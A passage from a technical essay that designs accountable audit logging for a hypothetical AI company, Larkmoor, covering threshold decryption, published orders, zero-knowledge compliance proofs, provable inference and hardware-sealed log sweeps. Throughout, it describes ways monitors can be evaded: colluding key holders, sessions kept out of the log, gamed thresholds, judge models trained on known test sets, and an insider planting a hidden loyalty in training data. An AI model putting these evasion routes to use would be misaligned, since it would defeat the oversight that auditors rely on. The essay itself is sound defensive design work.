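But an independent judge may not review an application carefully. A study of more than 33,000 search warrants in Utah found that judges approved 93% of them at the first review and took about three minutes on average (KSL NewsRadio, 2026). Members of the Utah judiciary dispute the study's conclusions. A high approval rate might mean that judges approve applications without much scrutiny, or that the police seldom submit weak ones. Either way, three minutes would not be enough to work out whether a research exemption covered what Voss asked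 for. Directors could spend an hour on the question and ask her colleagues what Exemption 12 was for.

A board committee can meet by phone within a day, but it can also put off a vote indefinitely. Under Larkmoor's contract, seven days of silence counts as a refusal, and the auditor can appeal any refusal to the arbitrator. Without such a clause, nobody could appeal the board's decision. A company that receives a warrant can challenge it in court before complying, but the person whose records it covers usually doesn't know about the warrant. That person's main chance to challenge it comes later, if prosecutors bring charges and the defense asks the court to exclude the evidence.

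The board can open an entry over any breach of company rules, but it can't override a promise to a customer. A warrant covers only evidence of a crime, but it can be used to open the customer's conversation as well as Voss's request.

Key holders also need to know that an order is genuine. Ukani and colleagues report that in 2023 Verizon received a forged search warrant and gave a stalker his victim's address. Criminals offer to impersonate the police for $100 to $250. Courts seal most of these documents, so clerks aren't allowed to confirm that a warrant exists. Company staff typically spend less than ten minutes reviewing one. OpenAI and many other companies receive legal requests through a portal run by an outside firm, which must check whether each person who registers is a police officer.

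An ordinary digital signature on the whole warrant would become invalid under current practice, because clerks print, scan and stamp warrants after the judge has signed. The WarrInt prototype instead checks whether anyone has changed the parts that matter, such as the account to search, and it caught every forgery in the tests. Board votes are easier for Larkmoor to verify. Each director signs the order digitally, and the key holders check the signatures with public keys that the directors gave them in person.

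### Publishing an order without revealing its target

If Larkmoor published order 7 in full, Voss could work out that it concerned her before the auditor had read anything. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution* describes a way to prevent this, which Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and Dan Boneh developed in 2014. At the time, the White House was planning to leave Americans' phone records with the phone companies and require the National Security Agency to get a warrant for them.

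The design has three parties: a data source, an investigator and a court. When the court issues an order, it publishes a sealed version, which commits the court to one record without revealing which. The investigator can read a record only if the court has issued a valid order for it and published the sealed version. If somebody later challenges the order, the court can unseal it, and everyone can see which record it covered. The court can still issue an unjustified order, but it can't later claim that the order was for something else. Kroll and his colleagues implemented one of their more advanced protocols and found it reasonably fast even for a national data set.

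The investigator can open a record without the data source learning which one. Larkmoor has good reason to want this, since someone on the log staff might warn Voss. In a simple version, the auditor downloads all thirty encrypted entries from the hour before midnight and sends the key holders only the wrapped key for Voss's entry.

Kleppmann (2021), in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, proposes a public log of the orders that messaging companies receive to intercept conversations. Each entry shows the country or region that issued the order, a code for the reason, the start and end dates, and a cryptographic commitment to a single device. The software on that device hands over its messages only after checking that the order is in the log and names the device. Since every order covers one device, mass surveillance would require a large number of entries, which the public would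 see. A company can add fake entries to hide the exact number of devices being watched, so the public count is an upper limit.

An oversight board in each jurisdiction sees the real warrants and checks that every one is lawful and names an individual suspect. Kleppmann concedes that the board might become too docile, and relies on public debate about the published totals if it does. Larkmoor copies much of this scheme, which uses a public log, as did an earlier MIT system for court orders. Each release order covers one person, the university group publishes the order's commitment, and the privacy organization receives a full copy within a week. That organization also holds a key, so it has the knowledge and standing to object.

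In Kleppmann's scheme, the device checks that an order has been published before acting on it. A log entry can't perform that check, so Larkmoor has to rely on the key holders to do it.

### Entries older than the order

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2021, ask whether mathematics could do the checking instead. They want a system in which investigators can't read a message without leaving a public trace, even if the police and the judge are both corrupt. Three functions, fixed when the system starts, define what it allows:

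- The *policy function* p(w) returns 1 if the rules permit warrant w at all. One example in the slides for Green and colleagues' talk is a rule that warrants must list individual people. Larkmoor's version might reject any order that covers more than one person or twenty entries.
- The *transparency function* t(w) determines what the public learns about the warrant, such as the total number in force. For order 7, it gives the last row of the table.
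- The *scope function* θ(w, meta) compares the warrant with a message's metadata, such as the sender and time, and returns 1 if the warrant covers that message.

A fourth function checks that the metadata is accurate. This check matters for a usage log too, because an order for Voss's entries would miss any that the server recorded under another name.

Before the police can start a search in this system, a judge must sign the warrant and the police must *activate* it by publishing the output of the transparency function and a proof that the policy function returned 1.

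Green and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access. *Prospective access* covers only messages that people encrypt after the warrant takes effect, as with a wiretap. *Retrospective access* also covers earlier messages.

In one prospective design, the police post their active warrants in encrypted form on a public ledger. To send a message, a user fetches the latest post and encrypts the message twice, once for the recipient and once for the police. The police can decrypt the second copy only if one of the posted warrants covers the message, and the sender can't tell whether one does. The general version is very inefficient, but a more efficient one works if every warrant names its targets. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* adds a guarantee for people who were never targets. Its authority periodically chooses whose messages it will be able to open, and can prove afterwards that it could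 not open a given person's messages.

An audit log needs retrospective access because audits mostly begin with something that has already happened. Nobody suspected Voss on 9 March, so no order was in force when the server encrypted her request. Once Larkmoor suspects her, the board could use prospective access by ordering the server to encrypt a second copy of her next thirty days of entries for the auditor, but that order would not cover the 9 March request.

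Green and colleagues do this with *witness encryption*, in which the key to a message is the solution to a puzzle. You could encrypt a message to a particular sudoku, for example, and anyone who solved the sudoku could read it. Larkmoor's server would encrypt each entry to a harder puzzle, whose solution is a properly signed release order that covers the entry and obeys the policy, together with proof that the required information about the order is on the public ledger. Since the order and proof would serve as the key, there would be no key holders to bribe and no key shares to steal.

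Ordinary witness encryption guarantees secrecy only for puzzles that have no solution. That doesn't help here, since a valid order for any entry could exist in principle. The system needs the stronger *extractable* form, in which anyone who can learn something about the message must have a solution, in the sense that it could in principle be extracted from their program.

Green and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable, because any secure retrospective system can be turned into an extractable witness encryption scheme. To encrypt a message, you simulate a user sending it through the system and hand over everything that the police, the judge and the bystanders would see. The solution to the puzzle is a record of the whole procedure, from the warrant to its publication. Anyone with such a record can open the message, because the system is designed to open messages once the procedure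 has been followed. If someone could open it without the record, they could also search in secret, which a secure system must prevent.

Cryptographers consider extractable witness encryption for arbitrary puzzles implausible, but the theorem requires a scheme for only one particular kind of puzzle. Green and colleagues say known techniques might work if the ledger and the rules were simple and centrally controlled. However, whoever controlled such a ledger could evade the safeguards. Green and colleagues conclude that a retrospective system with meaningful security is impractical with known techniques.

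This result does not apply to Larkmoor's log because the log offers a weaker guarantee. It is secure only if no three of its five key holders conspire, while Green and colleagues assume that every authority might. Companies can build a log like Larkmoor's today, but only by relying on the honesty of particular people or on hardware that works as its maker says.

### When key holders decrypt in secret

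If three key holders conspire, they can decrypt an entry by exchanging a few messages, without changing the log. This makes the misuse of a decryption key harder to detect than the misuse of a signing key, since a thief has to produce forgeries to use a signing key, and other people can find those.

The conspirators also need the encrypted entry, which Larkmoor stores, so three outsiders would have nothing to decrypt unless somebody leaked it to them. Corrupt leaders could decrypt an entry more easily, because they control the storage, the general counsel and the board chair, and need only one more holder.

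One remedy is to put each share inside a device that won't use it until someone has published an order. *Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) describes how such a device could work. It stores a decryption key and the last root it recorded from a public log. To decrypt, the operator must supply the request, the log's new root, an inclusion proof for the request, and a consistency proof that links the new root to the old one. The device checks both proofs, decrypts, and replaces the old root with the new one.

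An operator could cheat by keeping a private second log just for the device. Comparing roots among auditors won't reveal this, because the device can't reliably take part. Ryan proposes making the device sign its current root together with an unpredictable value, such as the date and that day's closing price on a stock exchange. At Larkmoor, the audit firm could send each holder's device a random number every morning and compare the signed roots it receives. If a device stopped responding, the firm would have to assume that its holder might be decrypting in secret.

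*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* describes a system of this type, built with sealed hardware. With 300,000 entries in the log, decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds and identifying a misbehaving decryptor took 69 milliseconds. Because attackers have repeatedly broken sealed hardware, the system stores only part of the key in it and leaves the rest with the user. Larkmoor gets similar protection from having five devices, as long as they don't all come from the same maker. Conspirators would need three willing holders and a way to break each of their devices. But lost shares have to be replaced, and any procedure for moving shares between devices gives holders another chance to copy them. The devices also can't check whether an order is justified, and can only ensure that a bad order leaves a record for the privacy organization to question.

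A different remedy is to catch the traitors afterwards. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, notes that a quorum can sell its key without risk of being caught. In the earlier toy example, the judge, the privacy organization and the university group held the shares 8, 5 and 4. Together they can work out the whole curve, including the general counsel's 9 and the board chair's 2. They could sell those two shares along with one of their own to throw suspicion on the counsel and the chair, or sell the private key, 7, which doesn't identify who sold it.

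Boneh and colleagues design encryption that lets an investigator trace a decryption program to at least one of the holders who built it. The investigator doesn't need to understand the program, and typically feeds it specially malformed messages and studies the outputs. Each holder has to store a much larger share. If fewer holders than the threshold build a program that needs extra help to decrypt, tracing works in some cases, while in others the investigator can only confirm a suspicion about a particular group. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) studies a related case, in which holders pool their shares and offer them for sale, but have too few to recover the secret.

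Tracing depends on a whistleblower who hands over the program. It also fails if the traitors keep their shares and decrypt on request, because they can refuse to answer as soon as they see a malformed message. Boneh and colleagues think buyers may dislike such a service, since the sellers would read the message first and might exploit it themselves. That concern is reasonable for secret auction bids but matters little at Larkmoor, where a corrupt executive might want just one entry, such as a complaint about her. The holders could send her their partial decryptions without seeing the text, leaving no program to trace.

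The third remedy is to choose holders who would suffer from a secret opening or gain from exposing one. The privacy organization would lose its reputation and probably its donors, while the university group might want to expose a conspiracy because it could publish the discovery. Larkmoor can strengthen this remedy by splitting each entry key into two halves. It wraps one half for all five holders and the other only for the three outsiders, any two of whom can unwrap it. Corrupt leaders would then have to win over two outsiders instead of one. Under the earlier assumptions, this cuts their chance of a secret opening from 14.3% to 0.7%, while the chance that enough holders are available for a legitimate order falls only from 99.9% to 99.2%.

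This split seems the most worthwhile of these measures because it adds little burden and targets the most important conspiracy. The devices are worth adding for anyone who can manage the backups. Tracing is better suited to markets in stolen keys than to a company log.

### The key-escrow objection

Many security experts would object to the entire arrangement. In *key escrow*, someone other than the users keeps a key to their encrypted data in case the authorities need it. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA-designed device for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two federal agencies, and the police could obtain both halves with legal authorization. The chip attached a field to each call so that the police could find the right key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that callers could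 forge this field. Only a 16-bit checksum protected it, so a caller could try the 65,536 possibilities to find a field that the other chip would accept but the police could not use. Few people bought the devices, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

When governments revived the idea of key escrow, fifteen security experts, including Blaze, Green, Benaloh and Schneier, answered with *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They made three main technical arguments against it. First, good systems now destroy their keys right after use so that a later break-in doesn't expose earlier messages, but escrow requires somebody to keep the keys. Second, escrow makes systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Third, a store of keys that opens everyone's data attracts the most capable attackers. The experts also warned that if one government gets access, others will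 demand it too, including governments that would use it against dissidents.

Later events have strengthened the third argument. In 2024, US officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, in part through the systems the companies maintain for lawful wiretaps. Green and colleagues cite earlier cases in which insiders and foreign states abused such systems. They also point out that two practical requirements conflict, because police must be able to use an escrowed key regularly, yet the key must be safe from foreign intelligence services. Someone also has to do the decryption when a paper warrant arrives, and that person could cheat.

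All of these points apply to Larkmoor. Its key holders keep keys for two years, while a more cautious design would destroy them at once. The log needs wrapped keys, proofs, labels, refreshed shares and a public list of orders, and a mistake in any of them could expose entries or make them unreadable. A retired judge and a privacy organization are unlikely to withstand a determined intelligence service for long. Because the key is divided, a thief must succeed three times, but Green and colleagues note that experts still disagree about whether divided keys and secure hardware are enough.

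### What the provider can already read

The usual reply is that an AI company differs from a messaging company. A messaging company that uses end-to-end encryption never sees what its users write, so escrow creates access where there was none. An AI provider usually sees the prompt anyway and could store it. Without encryption, any administrator with the right password could search Larkmoor's log. Encrypting the log under a divided key takes that access away, so the fair comparison is with the unencrypted log Larkmoor would otherwise keep.

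This reply is convincing for privileged use, because the 400 people in the log already know it exists. Blaze's trick wouldn't help them either, because Larkmoor's server encrypts the entry and Voss never handles the wrapped key. She also can't easily hide her request by encrypting it first, because if the model can understand the text, an auditor with the same model probably can too.

The reply fails when the provider would not otherwise have kept the text. A hospital with a zero-data-retention contract lets the provider see its prompts for a few seconds, but not store them for two years. If Larkmoor added those prompts to its sealed log, it would create a risk that the contract exists to prevent, however well it protected the key.

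Escrow also fails for services that run the model inside sealed hardware so that the provider can't read the prompts. These services resemble encrypted messaging, and an escrowed copy of each prompt would restore the access that the hardware removed. People who run a model on their own computers have no provider to see the text.

Even for text that the provider does see, a procedure for opening entries changes what governments can demand. A company that deletes prompts after a day can truthfully tell a court that last month's prompts are gone. Once Larkmoor keeps them and has five people ready to open them, a court or a new law could require the company to use the same procedure for tax cases, immigration cases or leaks to journalists. The key holders could object or resign, but a government could press the company to replace them. Dividing the key therefore protects much better against theft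 and secret misuse than against a lawful order that the system's designers would have opposed.

Larkmoor therefore limits the sealed log to privileged use. Customers' own conversations stay out of it unless someone like Voss pastes them in.

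## Proving that rules were followed without opening entries

Even if Larkmoor's auditor won a release order every week, almost all of the 8 million entries added to the log each year would stay sealed. The auditor must still check whether the people whose activity they record followed the rules. For rules about who approved what, or how often someone used a model, Larkmoor can supply a zero-knowledge proof that the rule was followed, which the auditor can check without seeing the log fields it is based on.

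### Sealed surveillance orders

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes the most fully worked model of such a system, designed for the court orders that, under American surveillance law, let police and prosecutors demand a user's data from a technology company. Judges often seal these orders so that the suspect doesn't find out, and many are never unsealed because the courts forget about them. The public has to rely largely on figures that companies volunteer, such as Google's report that it received 27,850 requests covering 57,392 accounts in 2016. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had proposed attaching a public cover sheet to every order, with details such as the suspected crime and the length of the seal. Frankle and colleagues wanted to give the public more assurance than a cover sheet would, while revealing less about each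 case.

In their design, everyone posts to a public ledger that nobody can edit:

1. The judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires.
2. The agency posts a commitment to the request it sends to the company, and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's posted commitment. It hands over the data, then posts a commitment to what it handed over and a proof that the order covered it.

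Once the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to open its commitment and compare the order with what followed.

The design assumes that courts follow the procedure but that agencies and companies might cheat. Frankle and colleagues cite a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, a forged signature would not have let the prosecutor produce the proof in step 2, because no judge would have posted a commitment to the order.

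### Three kinds of proof

The prototype can prove three kinds of statement about the commitments on the ledger, and each has a use in an AI log:

| Proof | What it shows | Use at Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whoever posted a commitment knows its contents and could open it | The server can open what it has logged |
| Equality | Two commitments hide the same thing, such as the email address in an order and in a request | A session used the exemption named in one particular approval |
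| Equality with one of many | A commitment hides the same thing as some other commitment on a list, without revealing which | A session used an exemption named in one of the quarter's approvals |

An equality proof reveals which order a request is based on, and so perhaps which judge signed it and when. In a district with little crime, that could be enough to alert a gang. A proof of equality with one of many avoids this by hiding the order in a group, which contained up to 1,000 orders in the tests. To make either kind of proof, the agency needs the salt from the judge's commitment, so the judge includes it in the sealed order.

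Frankle and colleagues ran the prototype on a computer with 16 processor cores. Each proof took up 287 bytes, however complicated the statement, and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking an equality proof took a few milliseconds, while checking a proof against a list of 1,000 commitments took 338 milliseconds. The prover had to store a key of several hundred megabytes for each kind of proof.

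Somebody has to create those keys from random numbers, and anyone who keeps the numbers can later prove false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, create the keys together. The keys are then sound if at least one participant chooses its numbers honestly and destroys them. At Larkmoor, the five key holders could do the same. Some newer proof systems rely only on hashes and have no secret to destroy, but their proofs are much larger.

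### One statement about Larkmoor's log

Larkmoor's most important rule about fields is that every session under an exemption needs an earlier approval from somebody entitled to give it. For session number i under exemption e, Larkmoor proves this statement:

∃ u, a, j, w : Session(R, i, u, e, w) ∧ Approval(R, j, a, u, e, w) ∧ j < i ∧ Listed(S, a, e, w)

The symbol ∃ means "there exist" and ∧ means "and". The auditor knows R, which is the root of the log's Merkle tree, and S, the root of a second tree that holds the board's list of who may approve which exemption. Larkmoor keeps four things secret: the user u, the approver a, the approval's entry number j, and w, which stands for all the salts and hashes needed to open the fields and connect them to the two roots. In words:

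- Entry i in the log records a session by some user under exemption e.
- Entry j in the same log records someone's approval for that user to use exemption e.
- The approval comes before the session.
- The approver is on the board's list for exemption e.

The third condition compares positions in the log instead of dates, so a backdated approval fails it. The auditor has to check independently that R matches a root they already hold and that S carries the board's signature. Otherwise Larkmoor could give a valid proof about an invented log.

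Frankle and colleagues' one-of-many proof gets slower to check as the list of candidates grows. Larkmoor can use the root instead of a list, because the root already covers every approval. It proves that it knows a path of 21 hashes from some approval up to the root, without revealing the path. The two paths in this statement take about 84 steps of SHA-256, roughly twice as many as the longest equality proofs in the 2018 tests, so a proof might take a few minutes on the same software. If 20,000 sessions a quarter used an exemption and each proof took three minutes, one computer would produce the quarter's proofs in about six weeks.

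Newer software is far faster. Solberg (2026) reports that *Sable*, a system built mainly for proving what a language model computed, takes 2.8 microseconds for each step of BLAKE3, a hash function comparable to SHA-256. At that rate, the steps for all 20,000 sessions would take about five seconds. Larkmoor's proofs would take longer, because that figure leaves out part of the work and Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, but computing time should not be a major concern.

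The wording of the statement deserves more attention. Dana Voss's session on 9 March satisfies all four conditions, because her deputy was on the board's list. Suppose the board adds a fifth:

Boss(a) ≠ u

Larkmoor now can't produce a proof for entry 1,506,318, so the auditor learns that this session broke the rule but not who was involved. The board would also want a condition about expiry dates, because even an approval from last year satisfies the statement above.

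### Limits on use

It is harder to prove that no account made more than three requests in a day to a model without refusal training, because the proof has to cover every such request that day. Larkmoor can do this by secretly sorting the requests by account number. Suppose the requests came, in order, from accounts 17, 31, 17, 52, 17 and 31. The sorted list is 17, 17, 17, 31, 31 and 52. If any account had made a fourth request, some number in the sorted list would equal the number three places after it, so Larkmoor proves that no such pair exists.

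Larkmoor also has to prove that sorting neither added nor dropped a request. The usual method is to commit to both the unsorted and sorted lists before picking a random number z. Inside the proof, Larkmoor subtracts each account number in a list from z and multiplies the results. If z is 100, the accounts 17, 31 and 17 give 83 × 69 × 83 = 475,341, and so do the same accounts in any other order. If Larkmoor had changed one 17 to an 18 to hide a request, the product would be 83 × 82 × 69 = 469,614. When z comes from a large enough range, lists that differ in more than their order almost never give the same product.

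Counting the requests directly can let an account over the limit pass, although the method sounds simpler. To prove that a count is at most 3, you show that 3 minus the count is a small non-negative number. But proof systems work with remainders after division by a prime, which are never negative. With the toy prime 11, an account with 13 requests gives 3 − 13 = −10, which becomes 1 and passes. Solberg warns that relations which hold only among remainders let a prover change the computation and still pass, and attaches bounds to every number in the system to prevent this. Real primes are much larger than 11, but whoever writes the rule into the proof system still has to remember the bounds, and an auditor who sees only a valid proof wouldn't notice that they were missing.

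The limit also has to apply to each person rather than each account. Otherwise, an executive with two accounts could make six requests a day, so the proof should use the staff list to replace each account with its owner.

### Totals

Larkmoor can prove the number of sessions in each category with the Pedersen commitments it already uses for output lengths. The server commits to 1 for each session in a category and to 0 for each session outside it, and Larkmoor opens only the total. Larkmoor must also prove that every hidden number is 0 or 1, because a −1 would cancel out a real session, and that each number matches the entry's category.

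Secure multiparty computation extends this to totals across several organizations. In Frankle and colleagues' system, courts compute figures such as how many orders they issued against Google in six months, and no court shows its own number to the others. At first, all the simulated judges took part equally, which was slow because the work grew with the square of the number of judges. A sum over 300 judges took nearly eight minutes. The calculation also stopped if one judge went offline.

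Frankle and colleagues modeled their design on the court system. Each judge splits a number into twelve random parts, sends one to each of the twelve federal circuit courts of appeals, and can then go offline. The twelve courts compute the sum together, and each judge's number stays secret as long as at least one court is honest. In a test, a sum over 1,000 judges took under 20 seconds. That time excludes sending the parts to the courts, and the test simulated all twelve courts on one computer, so a real network would be slower. The delay hardly matters for a report that comes out once or twice a year.

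Threshold questions, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google's data, take much longer to answer. The twelve-court version handled nearly 250 judges in about the time the equal version needed for 35, and the large tests took tens of minutes.

The six companies that signed the White House accord could use the same arrangement to publish the combined number of sessions they ran without refusal training. Each would split its count among several parties, such as a regulator, a university and a nonprofit. But Frankle and colleagues trust the courts to submit true figures, and companies reporting on themselves should not be trusted in the same way. Each company would have to prove that the parts it sent add up to the total in its committed log. With only six participants instead of 1,000, each company could also learn more about the others from the combined total.

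### When both sides stay silent

Frankle and colleagues admit that none of this helps if an agency and a company conspire. If only the agency cheats, the company sees a request that doesn't match the ledger and can report it. The agency can likewise report the company. If both cheat, they can post nothing, or post a false but consistent record, and the public can't tell. The researchers propose a legal rather than technical safeguard in which the judge checks that the ledger shows where the data came from when prosecutors bring it to court as evidence.

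At Larkmoor, Voss could conspire with the logging server's administrators to keep a session out of the log. The session would not need approval, count toward any limit or appear in any total, and every proof would still be valid. No judge would ask about it either, because Voss does not plan to present her 400 training examples in court.

Voss still has to get the examples into the next model. Larkmoor can add a check at that step by refusing to train on any model-written file unless it comes with a proof that its hash appears in a logged session. Voss could then claim that a person wrote the examples, but she would have to name that person, and it would be hard to explain how they wrote all 400.

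### Rules that are themselves secret

A published rule shows insiders how far they can go. If Voss knows that the auditor's software flags anyone who uses Exemption 12 on more than three nights a month, she can use it on three nights without being flagged. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (Goldwasser and Park, 2017) proposes a way to prove compliance with a rule without revealing it. The paper addresses secret laws in the US government, where officials may claim to follow rules that the public can't read.

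In this scheme, the commitments cover the rules as well as the records, and the proofs hide both. The record-keeper can't backdate entries and has to account for deletions. In one variant, an organization pays a fee, such as a fine for a violation, that depends on what its records contain, without revealing the contents.

If its rule were secret, Larkmoor could commit to "any session is allowed" and prove full compliance for years. Someone outside management therefore has to read the rule before it takes effect. Larkmoor could show its secret limits to the privacy organization and the audit firm, which would sign the commitment if the limits were strict enough. Voss would know that a limit existed but not what it was. Secrecy works for thresholds, but it seems a poor way to handle approval rules, because people can't be expected to obey a rule they have never seen.

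### Rules that need judgment

Every proof so far compares or counts fields. A rule such as "This prompt did not help plan a crime" can't be checked that way, because no field holds the answer. Larkmoor could have a model read each prompt and return "yes" or "no", then prove that an agreed model gave that answer. The proof would not show whether the model judged the prompt correctly. Such proofs used to take too much computation to be practical for large models, but that has changed quickly.

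In 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove a single run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion. Solberg's system takes 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and word fragment, or token. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a response. Solberg describes its performance, and Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, cites its developers' comparison of the proving time with an ordinary run:

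| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32 billion parameters | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 9 seconds for each 1,024 tokens, in batches |
| Time compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 71 to 93 times |
| Size of a proof | 111 to 500 MB | About 19 MB |
| Keeps the model's weights secret | No | Yes |

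The two multiples aren't directly comparable, because Solberg measured against a purpose-built program, while FlashProve's developers measured against vLLM, a widely used program for running models. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a nearly identical range for FlashProve, 70 to 95 times.

A fiftyfold overhead would be prohibitive for a public chatbot, but it is affordable for an audit log. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. If Larkmoor's entries averaged that length, proving a verdict on all 2 million would cost $128,000 a quarter and keep about 24 graphics processors busy. Employing more than 60 full-time readers instead would cost many times as much and expose the contents of every entry to them.

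The larger obstacles are keeping the prompt secret and handling its length. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge and treat the prompt as public. That suits a customer who wrote the prompt, but Larkmoor would have to hide it and also prove that it matches the commitment in the log. Solberg describes the techniques for hiding such a computation as standard, but says that combining them with this prover needs its own analysis. FlashProve hides the weights, and under its default policy each proof covers one token, which is enough for a "yes" or "no". But it can process at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Voss's request, with a page of code, three conversations and 400 examples, is far longer. Larkmoor would have to split the request, and a hidden loyalty might not be apparent in any single piece.

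Both systems also need exact arithmetic. Ordinary AI software rounds numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and how many requests it handles at once, and one changed word can change everything after it. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. This version picks the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time on a standard text. That mismatch is tolerable for a model that only reads logs, because Larkmoor can use the whole-number version as its reader and test its accuracy. It matters more when Larkmoor wants to prove that the output in an entry came from the model named there, since its staff use the ordinary version.

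### Proving a sample

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that second problem and aims to catch AI providers that secretly serve a cheaper model than the one customers pay for. The auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and demands a proof only after the response arrives, so the provider can't prepare a special answer.

They also found a way around the rounding problem. Before a model picks each token, it gives every candidate a score. The provider commits to these scores as it responds. If the auditor asks for a proof, the provider reruns the request on an exact copy of the promised model, forces it to pick the same tokens, and proves how much the two sets of scores differ. The differences are small if they come only from rounding, but large if the provider originally used a cheaper model.

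In tests by Guo and colleagues, keeping the necessary records slowed the service by at most about 1%. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as a normal one, but few requests were audited. With false alarms held to about one in 100,000, the method flagged at least 42% of responses from a smaller model and between 1.3% and 10.3% of those from the right model run at lower precision. The researchers estimate that auditing about 3,000 requests gives a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its traffic. They ran the checking step in sealed hardware rather than as a zero-knowledge proof, so their timings apply only if the auditor trusts the chip.

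Whether random sampling catches a cheat depends on the cheat's motive. A provider that wants to save money has to cheat often, so a small sample will find it. But Voss needs only a few sessions, and a quarterly check of 3,000 random entries out of 2 million would include any given one of hers about once in 700 quarters. Larkmoor can use sampling to confirm that its server generally records the right model name, but it should prove that every session followed the approval rule.

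Song proposes to sample within each response as well. The provider runs its usual software, and the proof covers only randomly chosen pieces of the computation. At the default settings, the provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth requires 2,073 checks instead of 315, which makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work. Song explicitly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee. That is reasonable for customers worried about value for money, but a system prompt that favors one account could do so by changing only a few words.

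### Proofs about training

To learn whether Voss's 400 examples reached Larkmoor's next model, the auditor needs a proof about that model's training. ZKAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues presented in 2024, was an early step toward such a proof. A developer publishes commitments to its training data and its finished model, with a proof that training on this data produced this model. Outsiders can then ask questions about the data, such as whether it contains a particular copyrighted work, and the developer answers each with another proof. ZKAudit worked for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are far smaller than current language models.

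*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. In a test on 512 tokens, proving the operations the method covers took 15.7 seconds for the smallest model and 130.6 seconds for the largest, which has about a hundred times as many parameters. Committing to the weights took roughly another two minutes per billion parameters. A full training run involves trillions of tokens, so a company could realistically prove only scattered samples of it.

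If Larkmoor had such a proof of training, it could also prove whether any file in the training data matches the hash of a file Voss saved. A tiny edit would defeat that comparison, so the auditor should ask for a comparison that tolerates small changes, which takes more computing. If the proof of training covered only samples, Voss might add the examples in a part that nobody had checked.

### Models that pass the test and fail afterwards

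Suppose Larkmoor uses a model to judge its entries and proves that this model caught 99% of the violations in a test set. The proof may be sound even though the model is useless. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for several schemes that certify a hidden model's accuracy, fairness or privacy. In one attack, a model scored over 99% on the auditor's data but under 30% on fresh data of the same kind.

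In the attack, a developer who knows the test data in advance writes training data to suit it, then trains the model in the ordinary way. This breaks no cryptography, and the developer honestly performs every step that the proof covers. Statistical tests that compared the training data with the auditor's data did not detect the attack. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. For some of the six, they based that judgment on the use of public test data, because the papers don't describe the audit in enough detail to settle the matter.

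The remedy proven secure is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training. In practice, the developer should commit to the model before the auditor chooses the test data.

Larkmoor's researchers would build its log-reading model, and Voss is their vice president. If she knew the test entries, she could have the model trained to recognize them and overlook her own entries. Larkmoor therefore commits to the model at the start of each quarter, and the audit firm then writes 500 new test entries. Larkmoor has to see these entries to run the model on them and produce the proof, so the firm can use each set only once.

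## Letting software read the entries in people's place

Sealed hardware avoids most of the computation needed to prove mathematically that an agreed model judged an entry. The model reads the entries at close to its ordinary speed, and the auditor relies on the chip's signed statement of which program ran. Another approach uses a model to summarize thousands of conversations at once, so that people see only the summaries. This works well for studying how people use AI, but badly for finding one person who misuses it.

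### A program that both sides sign

In April, Larkmoor and its audit firm want a model to read the previous quarter's 2 million entries and pick out the suspicious ones. They could do it like this:

1. They write a plan that lists the inputs, every step of the computation and the outputs. A step is either ordinary code or a prompt to a named model. Both sides sign the plan.
2. A machine with sealed hardware loads the program and produces an attestation. The key holders check that it matches the signed plan.
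3. Larkmoor sends in the encrypted entries. Three key holders send their partial decryptions, encrypted so that only this machine can read them, under a standing order that covers one sweep of the log. An ordinary computer can produce 2 million partial decryptions in a few hours at most.
4. The program rebuilds the Merkle tree and stops if the root differs from the one the auditors hold. Larkmoor therefore can't leave out an entry or replace it with a harmless one.
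5. The model reads each entry and picks a verdict from a fixed list.
6. A short piece of ordinary code releases the numbers of the flagged entries, with a code for the rule each may have broken. The machine then erases everything else.

Step 6 limits how much a misbehaving model can leak. Each flag consists of an entry number, which takes 21 bits, and a rule code, which might take 5. A sweep that may release at most 50 flags can therefore reveal no more than 1,300 bits, or about 160 bytes, which is far too little to hold Voss's page of code.

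The sweep has to include material that people paste into their prompts, because otherwise Voss could disguise her instructions as a customer's conversation. Larkmoor's customer contracts therefore have to let software read that material even when no person is allowed to.

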